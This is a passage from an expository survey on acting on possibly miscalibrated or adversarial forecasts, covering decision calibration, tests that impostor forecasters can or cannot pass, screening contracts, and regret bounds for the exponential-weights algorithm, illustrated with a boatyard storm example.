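Decision calibration is attractive because full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. A predictor that rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth has 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes but 92,378 for ten, and each forecast needs its own record of outcomes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that the number of samples needed even to distinguish a perfectly calibrated predictor from a badly miscalibrated one grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

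Checking calibration separately for each outcome is easy but can mislead. Suppose that on a third of days a predictor gives a 20% chance of a gale and a 20% chance of a hurricane. On another third it gives 20% for a gale and 0% for a hurricane, and on the rest 0% for a gale and 20% for a hurricane. If storms come only on the first group of days, with gales on 40% of them and hurricanes on another 40%, the gale forecasts and the hurricane forecasts are each calibrated. But an owner who adds the two forecasts to get the chance of any storm will get 40% on days when the true chance is 80%.

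Decision calibration needs far less data than full calibration. But Gopalan and colleagues show that achieving it for all decision-makers at once requires solving a computational problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. This problem doesn't arise when the possible decisions are few and known in advance.

### What caution costs in practice

Kiyani and colleagues tested the minimax rule on two public datasets. In one, the user forecasts daily demand for shared bicycles and sets capacity at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times a nominal level. In the other, the user forecasts California house values and chooses an investment multiplier of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. Utility was 0.9 times the multiplier times the outcome, minus a cost that rose with the multiplier. They used 60% of each dataset to train a small neural network, 20% to compute the minimax rule and 20% for testing.

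The experiments relied on a single test, which weights each error by the forecast. A network with a linear final layer passes this test on its training distribution once training has minimised its squared error, so a very common kind of model provides the guarantee without extra work. The experiments used the ordinary test data and two artificial changes to the outcomes that preserved the guarantee, one designed to make best response perform worse and the other to make the minimax rule perform worse.

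| Outcomes | Bicycles: best response | Bicycles: minimax | Housing: best response | Housing: minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for minimax | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, the minimax rule yielded about 2% less utility than best response for bicycles and 4% less for housing. In the worst case for best response, it yielded about 5% and 7% more. A user who maximizes expected utility across these two scenarios would prefer the minimax rule only if they thought the worst case had a probability above roughly 37% for bicycles or 45% for housing. Those probabilities are high for scenarios that the researchers constructed rather than observed, so the main reason to use the rule is to have a guarantee.

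### When the user knows only the size of the error

Sometimes the user knows roughly how far off the forecasts may be, but not which tests they pass. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a forecast and the true frequency behind it, and maximum calibration error is the largest gap. Bairaktari and colleagues note that when utilities run from 0 to 1, the swap regret from best response is at most twice the expected calibration error. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) states that calibration decision loss measures the worst regret exactly. In the reversed example, the expected calibration error is 0.2 and costs run from 0 to 100, so the bound is 40 a day, while the actual swap regret is 10.

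Calibration error is hard to measure when forecasts rarely repeat, because even a perfectly calibrated predictor looks improvable on any finite record. If it gives 31.4% once and a storm follows, a user looking back would have done better to treat "31.4%" as certainty. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both cap the swap regret of plain best response and reliably approach zero on growing samples from a calibrated predictor. Users can avoid this problem by rounding the forecasts before acting on them. The number of rounding levels should be about the cube root of the number of days on record, so an owner with 1,000 days would round to tenths.

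In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) suppose that the error may be as large as α and choose the threshold for action with the smallest worst-case regret, measured against the best threshold in hindsight. Under this rule, the boatyard keeps its original threshold of 20% until α exceeds 0.2, because up to that point a forecast of 20% could be too high or too low by the same amount, and the two mistakes would cause the same loss.

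Suppose the maximum error is 0.25. When the forecast is 20%, the true chance could be as high as 45%, in which case leaving the boats out would cost 25 more than protecting them. Protecting them unnecessarily can never waste more than 20, because the true chance can't fall below zero. Lowering the threshold to 15% makes the worst-case excess cost 20 for either mistake. If 0.25 is only the average error, the error could be much larger on some days, and the best threshold falls to nearly zero.

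The reversed predictor is never wrong by more than 20 points, so an owner who followed this method would keep the 20% threshold, trust the forecasts and pay 25. An owner who knew instead that the forecasts were right on average would ignore them and pay 20. Both owners follow a minimax rule, but they have different guarantees about the predictor and measure harm differently.

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on records of 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. A model that left out whether patients had suffered from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, was much less calibrated for those who had. For some treatment thresholds, using it on that group was worse than treating everyone or no one. Allowing for an expected error of 0.2 almost entirely removed this harm. But with plenty of training data, allowing for too large an error gave up much of the model's benefit,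 so the user still needs a realistic estimate of α.

### Insurance against a wrong forecast

Zhao and Ermon's betting scheme shifts the cost of errors from the user to the predictor. The user chooses any action and sets the stake equal to the difference between that action's costs in the two outcomes. In the reversed example, the owner bets on the "10%" days, when the boats are out, and needs no bet on the "30%" days, when they are protected. The owner's average cost is then 15 a day, as if the forecasts had been correct. The predictor loses an average of 10 a day, the same amount its errors would otherwise have cost the owner.

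A predictor can't keep this up indefinitely, and some users may bet because they know more than it does. Zhao and Ermon's algorithm adjusts the forecasts based on past wins and losses, and quotes a margin around each probability that widens after losses. If stakes are bounded, the predictor's average loss tends to zero however users bet and whatever the weather. By the proven bound, though, halving the average loss takes at least sixteen times as many bets.

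They also simulated an airline selling such insurance against delays, using 2015 flight records from one large carrier and invented passenger preferences. Cautious passengers, who would otherwise have assumed the worst about delays, became more willing to fly. The airline's revenue rose, and so did the combined benefit to the airline and its passengers. The scheme doesn't help with losses that money can't compensate for.

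### The promise has to hold on the day of use

A predictor that was calibrated on past forecasts may not be calibrated on new ones if circumstances change, even if the predictor stays the same. Suppose a predictor says 10% every day, when the true chance is 5% in summer and 25% in winter. If three-quarters of the days fall in summer, the forecast is calibrated over the year. But an owner who uses the yard only in winter and trusts the forecast will leave it unprotected and lose 25 a day on average, when protecting it would cost 20.

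*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) shows how to find the extra tests that would cover a declared range of such shifts. In the boatyard case, checking the forecasts on winter days as well as over the whole year would cover every mix of the two seasons. In a synthetic study with 240 contexts, full coverage took three extra tests, and two of them removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case error in the predicted value of decisions. The method assumes that only the mix of circumstances changes, and that the chance of each outcome in a given circumstance stays the same.

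If those chances change too, reweighting old records can't help. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough. After a 5% shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, recalibrating on fresh data restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of cases the system answered. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring was also slow, and detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that classify satellite images. Recalibrating one model on clear images barely changed its calibration error under heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

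An adversarial predictor can choose when to stop giving honest frequencies, like the source that saves its lie for a costly day. After a run of correct forecasts at the stormier boatyard, it could start swapping its 10% and 30% forecasts, which would raise the owner's average cost from 15 to 25 a day.

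## Testing a predictor: impostors who pass and tests that limit the harm

The guarantees in the last section hold only if the predictor is calibrated, and often the user's only evidence of that is the predictor's record. But an impostor who knows nothing about the weather can still earn a good record, whatever the weather turns out to be, if they know how the user will judge the forecasts.

### How an impostor stays calibrated

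In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) imagines a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker, who decides each day whether it will rain. The forecaster wants to minimize the average calibration error.

Suppose first that the forecaster uses a deterministic method, meaning one with no element of chance. The rainmaker can then work out each forecast in advance, and makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however sophisticated the method.

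Now suppose the forecaster chooses partly at random. The rainmaker may know the method and all the past forecasts, but has to choose the weather before seeing today's random draw. In the 1990s, Foster and Vohra proved that some randomised method will almost certainly be calibrated in the long run, whatever the rainmaker does, a result they present in *Calibration* (2011). Hart recalls that several journals rejected the original paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

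Hart's proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% would mean a true chance between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the frequency of rain would probably be within 5 points of that range, so the forecast would be wrong by at most 10 points.
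2. If the number of days and the list of possible forecasts are both finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, including randomised ones, then a single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them.
3. The forecaster uses that strategy. Because it works against every rainmaker, the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the weather.

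The second step is valid here only because the options are finite and the players can randomise. The same reasoning can fail elsewhere. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. He also shows that 1,000 days are enough for the forecaster to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 points, and a million days are enough for 1 point.

The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing one, but other researchers have found simple constructions. One method tracks, for each forecast probability, how many more rainy days have followed it than it implied. Suppose there have been three too many rainy days after forecasts of 40%, and three too few after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, either the surplus at 40% grows by 0.6 or the shortfall at 50% shrinks by 0.5. If it stays dry,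 either the surplus shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall grows by 0.5. The two errors together therefore grow by an average of only 0.05, whichever weather the rainmaker chooses. If the surplus and shortfall differ in size, the forecaster uses a biased coin.

Calibrated forecasts are safe to act on even if they come from an impostor, but the user may pay the impostor for knowledge it doesn't have, or turn down a better predictor.

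### Why stricter tests also fail

The user could look for patterns that calibration misses. Foster and Vohra give an example in which dry and rainy days alternate. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated, but checking odd and even days separately would expose it. If two dry days alternate with two rainy days, the same forecast passes this check too. Even if the user adds every check that a computer program could carry out, an impostor can pass them all in the long run. Foster and Vohra explain that these checks ensure only that the forecasts fit the past, while a user wants forecasts that will fit the future.

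Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about any test that ends after a fixed number of days and rarely rejects a predictor who knows the true probabilities. For example, a one-day test that must pass such a predictor at least 95% of the time has to pass anyone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain, whether or not it rains. Otherwise, when the true chance was 50%, it would reject the correct forecast at least half the time.

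Over more days, an impostor has to randomise, and the minimax argument works as before. An impostor who knew how the weather arose could announce the true theory and pass 95% of the time. This holds even if a lottery first selects one of several theories, because the lottery and the theories together form a single theory that the impostor could announce. So some randomised strategy must pass about 95% of the time whatever the weather.

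Foster and Vohra explain why keeping the test secret and scoring the forecasts for accuracy both fail as remedies. The impostor can treat a secret test as a lottery over known tests. If each of those tests rarely rejects the truth, the lottery does too, and the impostor can still pass. Scores can show which of two forecasters did better, but to judge one forecaster alone, the user would need to know what score the true probabilities would have received.

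Researchers call a test manipulable if an impostor can probably pass it on every possible sequence of outcomes. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, describes the field as strategic hypothesis testing. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, report that an impostor can pass any standard test that uses only the announced forecasts and the outcomes, even with endless data. This result assumes that the test rarely rejects the truth and that the user places no limits on what the truth might be.

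These proofs don't explain how to construct the impostor's strategy, which may be too complicated to use. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Vohra and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that exploits this complexity. It reads the sequence of rainy and dry days as a large number followed by a proposed list of its factors. If the list is correct, the test fails any predictor who hadn't given it a high probability. The test is quick to run because multiplying the factors is easy, but an impostor would have to factor large numbers to pass, so its security depends on how hard factoring is. Foster and Vohra conclude that users should be sceptical when a very complicated predictor passes a simple test.

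### Asking for the whole theory

Another way to stop impostors is to ask for more than daily forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) explain in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that a test impostors cannot pass has to use predictions that depend on data not yet observed when the test rejects the forecasts. The predictor therefore has to provide a complete theory at the start, giving the chance of rain after every possible history, including those that never happen.

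Olszewski and Sandroni construct such a test in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009). The user first lists infinite sequences of weather so that every finite record matches the beginning of at least one. For example, the list could include every sequence in which it eventually stops raining for good. For each listed sequence, the user then asks how long a match with the actual weather, followed by a departure, would have to be to count as surprising under the theory.

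The test has a series of levels, each with a stricter standard for surprise. At level k, a match with the first listed sequence is surprising if it is long enough that the theory gives it a probability of at most 1/2^(k+1). The limit for the second sequence is 1/2^(k+2), and so on. If the theory gives rain a 50% chance every day, for instance, a match with the third sequence must last at least k + 3 days. The test rejects the theory if the weather isn't one of the listed sequences but produces a surprising match at every level.

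The true theory is safe because the probabilities at level k add up to at most 1/2^k, which shrinks towards zero as k rises, so the probability of surprises at every level is zero. The list of sequences is the same for every theory, so however an impostor randomises, a long enough match with a listed sequence will count as a surprise under almost any theory they might have drawn. The impostor is therefore certain to fail on some sequences of weather.

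The set of such sequences can be improbable even though it is topologically large. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that for any one probability distribution over the weather, an impostor can make failure as improbable as they like under that distribution. If a user has a definite prior and an impostor knows it, the user should therefore expect the impostor to pass.

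The test may also take a very long time to expose an impostor. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows that for any test that rarely rejects the truth, and any number of days, an impostor can find a strategy that will probably survive that long whatever the weather. This is because stopping a test on a given day turns it into a test with a deadline, which an impostor can pass. If the owner plans to run the boatyard for thirty years, an impostor can prepare to last that long. Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem in finance, where fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of large losses.

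### Ruling out some theories in advance

The impostor's strategy works because a lottery over possible theories is itself a possible theory. This may not be true if the user knows enough about the weather to rule out some theories.

Suppose the user knows that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, and that this chance is one of the ten values 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The test requires the predictor to name the chance in advance. After enough days, the user can tell from the frequency of rain which value is correct. An informed predictor will almost always pass, but an impostor who guesses at random will pass only one time in ten.

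This test would reject a predictor who honestly said that two of the values were equally likely. To allow for such predictors, the user could accept any theory in which the order of the rainy and dry days doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Sandroni and Shmaya show that an impostor can then pass any test that has a deadline, rarely rejects the truth, and uses only the announced forecasts and outcomes. This is true even though the user can estimate the chance of rain as accurately as they like, given enough days. Sandroni and Shmaya also construct a test that uses endless data and that an impostor cannot be sure of passing. Here the user needs both the restriction on theories and the endless data.

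Foster and Vohra describe another restriction, which allows only theories that let the predictor learn from data and eventually finish learning. The predictor must name a date by which they can make sharp predictions about long-run frequencies. An informed predictor passes, but an impostor limited to the same kinds of theory cannot be sure of passing.

*Merging and Testing Opinions*, by Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), shows more generally that if predictors may be strategic, a user can test and reject their opinions only when the data would bring Bayesians with different opinions into agreement. *Testable forecasting* (2021) studies which classes of theories are testable and finds that the best tests compare the predictor's theory with that of a hypothetical Bayesian observer.

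All of these tests require the user to already know something about the weather. Even a predictor who knows the truth may fail if the truth lies outside the permitted class.

### Comparing predictors with each other

A second predictor can sometimes replace that prior knowledge. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the rest. Ana knows which days are which and forecasts accordingly. Ben knows nothing and forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but it rains 80% of the time on the days when Ana says 80%, so comparing their forecasts shows that Ben is uninformed.

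In cross-calibration, a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, the user groups days by the combination of forecasts that all the predictors gave, then checks each predictor within each group. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) reports that a predictor who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If such a predictor is present, an impostor has a chance of passing only in a topologically small set of cases.

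Kavaler and Smorodinsky compare two predictors by the probabilities they gave to the weather that occurred. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50%, and one predictor always says 60% while the other always says 10%. After five rainy days and five dry ones, the first predictor's forecasts give that record about 135 times the probability that the second's do. The first predictor's rank is its share of the sum of the two probabilities, or 99.3%. The ranking correctly favours the predictor that was closer to the true chance, though neither was right.

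If the user knows that one of two predictors is informed, a similar test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein either identifies that predictor or shows that the two gave similar forecasts. In the second case, choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

Comparing predictors helps less if both might be impostors. Foster and Vohra cite a proof that two impostors can pass a test meant to select only predictors who know the truth, even without coordinating their forecasts. They also point out that an impostor who knows a rival's method in advance can treat the rival as part of the test, so the earlier results apply again. Comparison therefore works best when the predictors cannot anticipate each other and the user has good reason to think that one is informed.

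### Contracts that only informed experts accept

A user could offer a contract that impostors would turn down, instead of waiting for a test to expose them. People already buy probabilistic forecasts on a large scale. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of credit ratings, which are in effect forecasts of default.

Suppose the contract pays an expert 10 for a theory and imposes a penalty of 100 if a test rejects it. If the test passes a true theory 95% of the time, an informed expert expects to gain 5. But an impostor who can also pass about 95% of the time, whatever the data, expects to gain almost as much. Changing the payment or the penalty won't help, because it affects both in the same way.

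Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) described a flaw in the idea that data can weed out bad theories. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) start from this flaw and argue that payments tied to a theory's performance can still identify worthless theories, as long as an informed expert can gather more information.

Suppose the payment is 45, the penalty is 100, and a pilot study would cut an informed expert's chance of the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8. An expert with a 1/2 chance of the penalty expects to lose 5 and should turn the contract down. An informed expert who runs the pilot study expects to gain 7.5 before paying for the study. An impostor could run the same study but wouldn't know what its results implied about later data. In the worst case, the results would imply nothing, and the impostor's chance of the penalty would still be about 1/2.

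At these prices, the informed expert will accept only if the study costs less than 7.5. The user also needs a rough idea of how useful the study is. If the study reduced the chance of the penalty only to 0.47, an informed expert wouldn't accept even if the study were free.

Competition between experts can replace a pilot study. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each of two experts according to how much more accurate they were than the other, plus a small bonus. Suppose accuracy is measured by squared error and the bonus is 0.02. An expert who knows the true chance can expect at least the bonus. An impostor who thinks the chance could be either 10% or 50% can limit the damage by forecasting 30%. But if the rival knows the truth, the impostor expects to score 0.04 worse, which is more than the bonus, and so expects a net loss.

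This works even if the user observes only one outcome. But it assumes that impostors judge a contract by its worst case and that each thinks the other might be informed. Two impostors who agree to give identical forecasts can both collect the bonus without risk.

### When nobody sees the results of rejected advice

The boatyard owner can check rejected advice against the weather. Many decisions don't allow this. For example, a company that turns down a project its adviser recommended will never find out how the project would have gone.

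Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an outsider could tell which of two decision makers was better informed. His main example is a government and an opposition that proposes its own policies. The public sees the results of the government's choices, but not of the opposition's proposals unless the two coincide. Each side cares only about being judged the better informed.

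Babichenko mainly studies tests that score every round by the same rule and pick the winner by average score. If the two sides choose at the same time, one such test will identify the better-informed side in the long run, even if the decisions change from round to round. If one side can respond to the other's choice, no test of this kind works in general, even if they face the same decision every time. This is a serious limitation, because oppositions usually respond to what governments do. However, if every decision is between a safe option and a risky one, a test can work when the adviser has to commit first, but not when the decision-maker does.

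Testing can also make the decisions worse, because the decision-maker has a reason to choose whatever will win the test, which may not be what is best for the public. Choosing at random between two options would achieve half the benefit of the best decisions, and no test of this kind can both do better than that and identify the better-informed side.

The test works only if both sides respond to it. Babichenko shows that if both simply chose what they thought best, no one could tell from the record whether following the adviser would have led to better results. So someone who wants to learn whom to trust may have to accept worse decisions in the meantime. This conflict usually doesn't arise when predictors give probabilities and everyone sees the outcomes, because the tests reward accurate forecasts.

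### Tests that let impostors through but limit the harm

Olszewski and Peski point out that research on testing experts rarely specifies how a user benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. If the user mainly wants to make good decisions, it may not matter that an impostor passes the test, as long as the impostor does little harm.

Echenique and Shmaya, in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, design a test with this aim. The user has their own theory of how events will unfold, and someone offers them a new one. The test is guaranteed to pass the new theory if it is true, and passes a false one only when adopting it in place of the original would not cause substantial harm.

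A simpler rule than Echenique and Shmaya's construction shows how a user can limit the risk of being fooled. The user divides the probability of the observed weather under the rival theory by its probability under the user's own theory, updates this ratio as observations come in, and adopts the rival theory only if the ratio reaches 20. According to the user's own theory, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1/20.

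To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the rival theory at odds that are fair under the user's theory. The gambler's wealth always equals the ratio. Under the user's theory, no plan for when to stop can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1. But if the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1/20, stopping at 20 would raise it above 1.

Suppose the boatyard owner believes that there is a 10% chance of a storm every day, whatever anyone forecasts. A rival predictor claims to recognise unsettled days, and forecasts 40% on those days and 2.5% on the rest. Each day, the owner multiplies the ratio by one of four numbers:

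| Rival's forecast | If a storm comes | If the day stays calm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2.5% | 0.25 | 1.08 |

If a fifth of days are unsettled and the rival is right about the storms, the ratio grows by about 10% on a typical day and reaches 20 after about a month. If the rival is an impostor who forecasts 40% on a random fifth of days, the ratio shrinks by about 9% on a typical day.

If the owner's theory is correct, the forecasts carry no information, and at worst they lead the owner to protect the boats every day, which would cost 10 a day more than never protecting. Since the chance of ever adopting a false theory is at most 1/20, the owner's expected loss is at most 0.50 a day.

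Unlike Echenique and Shmaya's test, this rule doesn't guarantee that a true theory will pass. If the rival's forecasts soon become almost identical to the owner's, the ratio may never reach 20, although the owner then loses little by ignoring them. The 1/20 bound also relies on the owner's initial theory and doesn't cover an adversary that can foresee storms and waits to lie until the owner trusts it. The owner can limit the damage by continuing to update the ratio and dropping the predictor if the ratio falls too far.

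The guarantee in Echenique and Shmaya's test protects one user at a time. They also study societies of cautious users who start with different theories. Some versions of the test can stop such a society from learning, because it collectively rejects most theories, whether true or false. With other versions, it accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

A user can also pay predictors in a way that discourages them from doing harm. Sandroni (2014), in *At Least Do No Harm*, shows that suitable incentives lead informed experts to report honestly and uninformed ones to repeat the user's original view. This works even if the user has only one outcome by which to judge the expert and doesn't know the expert's attitude to risk.

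Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance of a storm and offers the expert a contract based on squared error. The expert is paid according to how much smaller their forecast's error is than that of the 10% forecast, and pays the owner if it is larger. An expert who repeats 10% receives nothing, whether or not the storm comes. An expert who knows that the chance is 40% can expect to earn 0.09 by saying so. An impostor who says 40% will lose 0.09 on average if the chance is really 10%, so an impostor who wants to avoid the worst case will repeat 10%, and the owner will act as they would have without the advice. The contract may not restrain an adversary who gains more from the owner's mistake than the contract can take away.

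## Regret: using advice when nothing is assumed about the advisers

A user who repeatedly consults several predictors can divide their trust among them and shift it as results come in, without deciding in advance which one to believe. With the right method, the user will do almost as well as the predictor that turns out to be best, even if some or all of the predictors are guessing, broken or lying. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) analyses this approach for yes-or-no predictions, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

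*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) describes the problem as a game with T rounds and N advisers. In each round, the environment chooses the outcome and every adviser's advice. The user hears the advice, acts, and then learns the outcome. Each adviser's advice has a loss between 0 and 1, which is what the user would have lost by following it. Regret is measured against the total loss of the best single adviser in hindsight. Because the environment chooses both the advice and the outcomes, any guarantee holds even when the two are coordinated against the user.

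### Why the user has to hedge

Suppose one of ten advisers is never wrong, but the user doesn't know which. The user can follow the majority and drop every adviser who makes a mistake. Each time the user is wrong, at least half of the remaining advisers were wrong too, so the user makes at most three mistakes.

If no adviser is perfect, this rule may leave the user with no advisers. A safer rule is to halve an adviser's weight after each mistake and follow the weighted majority. Each time the user is wrong, the total weight falls by at least a quarter, while an adviser with 100 mistakes still has a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰. If that adviser is the best of the ten, the user makes at most 248 mistakes.

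That is a lot more than 100, and no rule without randomness can guarantee fewer than twice the best adviser's mistakes. Suppose one adviser always says yes and another always says no. An adversary, like the rainmaker in Hart's forecasting game, can make the user of such a rule wrong on all 1,000 days, but one of the two advisers will be wrong on at most 500.

Choosing an adviser at random solves this problem, as it did for Hart's forecaster. Averaging the advice also works if the user can split the decision and a compromise does at least as well as the options do on average. For example, an owner with many boats could protect 30% of them.

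### The exponential-weights algorithm

The standard method works as follows:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow one adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, or take the weighted average of their advice.
3. After seeing the outcome, multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate.
4. Use the new weights in the next round.

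If the user knows the number of rounds, T, a good learning rate for N advisers is √(8 ln N / T). With 10 advisers and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.136, so a loss of 1 reduces an adviser's weight by 13%. An adviser whose total loss is 20 more than the leader's has about 7% of the leader's weight.

With this learning rate, the user's expected regret is at most √((T ln N)/2), or about 34 units in the example. The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at N. At the end, W is at least as large as the best adviser's weight alone, so

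ln(W_end / N) ≥ −η × (best adviser's loss) − ln N

In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). An inequality due to Hoeffding shows that the logarithm of this factor is at most −η times the user's expected loss, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds and combining the two results gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large if the user learns too slowly, and the second is large if the user overreacts to single results. The recommended learning rate makes them equal, at about 17 units each.

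The proof assumes nothing about the advisers except limits on their losses. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on this generality because its advisers change during the game and may adapt to the adversary.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove several variants of the bound. For 1,000 rounds, and ten advisers unless the table gives another number, they work out as follows:

| Situation | Regret is at most about |
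|---|---|
| Standard case | 34 |
| 1,000 advisers | 59 |
| 1,000,000 advisers | 83 |
| The user doesn't know the number of rounds | 68 |
| The user knows that the best adviser will lose only 20 in total | 12 |
| Actual regret, with 95% probability, when the user picks advisers at random | 73 |
| Compared with the best plan that changes adviser at most twice | 100 |

Adding advisers raises the regret bound only slightly because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. In the last row, the user therefore treats every plan that switches advisers up to twice as a separate adviser, for a total of about 400 million. This would help if, say, one forecaster was best in summer and another in winter.

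### How much better could a user do?

No method can improve much on exponential weights in general. Suppose a fair coin decides every outcome, and each of ten advisers also predicts by tossing a coin. Any user will be wrong about 500 times in 1,000 rounds, but the luckiest adviser will probably make fewer mistakes, about 24 fewer on average. Whatever method a user follows, some sequence of outcomes must therefore lead to a regret of at least about 24. As the numbers of rounds and advisers grow, the ratio between this lower bound and √((T ln N)/2) approaches 1. Orabona and Pal (2015) prove a version for finite numbers of rounds and advisers in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, though their formula gives a positive bound only with tens of thousands of advisers.

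An adversary can cause more regret than coin tosses would. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, calculate the worst-case regret for five advisers when the user plays as well as possible. As the number of rounds T grows, this regret approaches 0.69√T, or about 22 units for 1,000 rounds. Over the same 1,000 rounds, coin tosses would cause a regret of about 18, and exponential weights guarantees at most 28.

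The worst adversary for five advisers ranks them by their records so far, then tosses a coin to decide whether the first and third will be right or the other three will. Researchers had conjectured that for any number of advisers, the worst adversary would set the odd ranks against the even ones. Calder and Drenska show that this is false for five. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves that with six or more advisers, no fixed pattern of ranks is always the worst. The adversary also has to consider how far apart the advisers' records are.

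### What the guarantee is worth

A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best adviser is worthless if all the advisers are bad. If the best of ten advisers is wrong on 600 days out of 1,000, the guarantee only limits the user's expected mistakes to 634, while tossing a coin would lead to about 500.

The user can fix this by adding an imaginary adviser who always recommends what the user would do without advice. At the boatyard, that is never to protect. The largest daily loss there is 100, so one unit of regret is worth 100. With eleven advisers, the owner's expected cost over 1,000 days is at most 3.5 a day more than the cost of never protecting. If storms come on one day in ten, the owner's expected cost is at most 13.5 a day, even if an adversary controls all ten real advisers. An owner who believed a backwards sensor would pay 28 a day. Over 10,000 days, the limit on the extra cost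 falls to 1.1 a day.

The owner can also add a reversed copy of each real adviser, making 21 in all. This raises the bound only to 3.9 a day and lets the owner benefit from an adviser that is reliably wrong. If one of the ten is the backwards sensor, following its reversed copy costs 2 a day, so the owner's cost is at most 2 + 3.9 = 5.9 a day.

A more ambitious benchmark is the best decision in every round. In *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, Babichenko and Garber (2018) note that nobody can match this benchmark in general when the data are adversarial. They show that a user can sometimes beat every adviser by learning to combine their reports, but they assume that the advisers are honest, share a prior and apply Bayes' rule.

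### What the guarantee assumes

Although the guarantee assumes nothing about the advisers' motives or competence, it does depend on the user's situation.

After each round, the user has to find out what loss each adviser's recommendation would have led to. The boatyard owner can work this out from the weather. In a bandit problem, the user sees only the result of the action they took. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, cite a regret bound for EXP3, a popular bandit algorithm, that comes to about 400 units for ten actions and 1,000 rounds, twelve times the bound with full feedback. If the user gets no feedback, the advisers' weights never change.

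The guarantee also requires a known limit on losses, because the regret bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a storm could cost the owner 10,000 instead of 100, the guarantee for ten advisers would allow regret of about 340 a day, when protecting the boats costs only 20 a day. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) studies losses with no fixed limit, where a rare loss may be enormous. One condition it considers does make an assumption about the advisers, namely that one of them is best and that relying on any other adds at least a fixed amount to the average loss, apart from deviations that total no more than a "corruption budget".

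The user must be able to survive mistakes. A regret of 34 could mean 34 losses of the maximum size, so the bound doesn't protect an owner whom a single unprotected storm would bankrupt. The bound also gives equal weight to early and late losses, though a bankrupt owner never reaches the later rounds. It doesn't help with a one-off decision either, because for one round and ten advisers the bound is 1.07, which is more than the user could lose.

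The comparison with the best adviser treats the outcomes as fixed. This is reasonable for the weather, but less so for a stock market or an opponent in a game, which may react to what the user does.

### When the adversary reacts

The regret bound for exponential weights still holds against an adversary who reacts to the user's past actions, but it is less meaningful. Regret compares the user's action with another action on the same day, after the same history. It ignores how the adversary might have behaved if the user had been choosing differently all along. Arora and colleagues describe this as imagining an adversary who reacts to one sequence of actions while the user secretly plays another.

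A user could even achieve low regret by provoking the adversary. Suppose one action always makes the adversary set every loss to its maximum in the next round. If the user keeps repeating that action, every alternative has the same loss, so regret hardly grows even though the user loses as much as possible.

Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret as the user's loss minus what the user would have lost by repeating the best single action from the start, with the adversary reacting to that action instead. Users want policy regret to be sublinear, meaning its average per round shrinks to zero over time, but Arora and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this against every reactive adversary.

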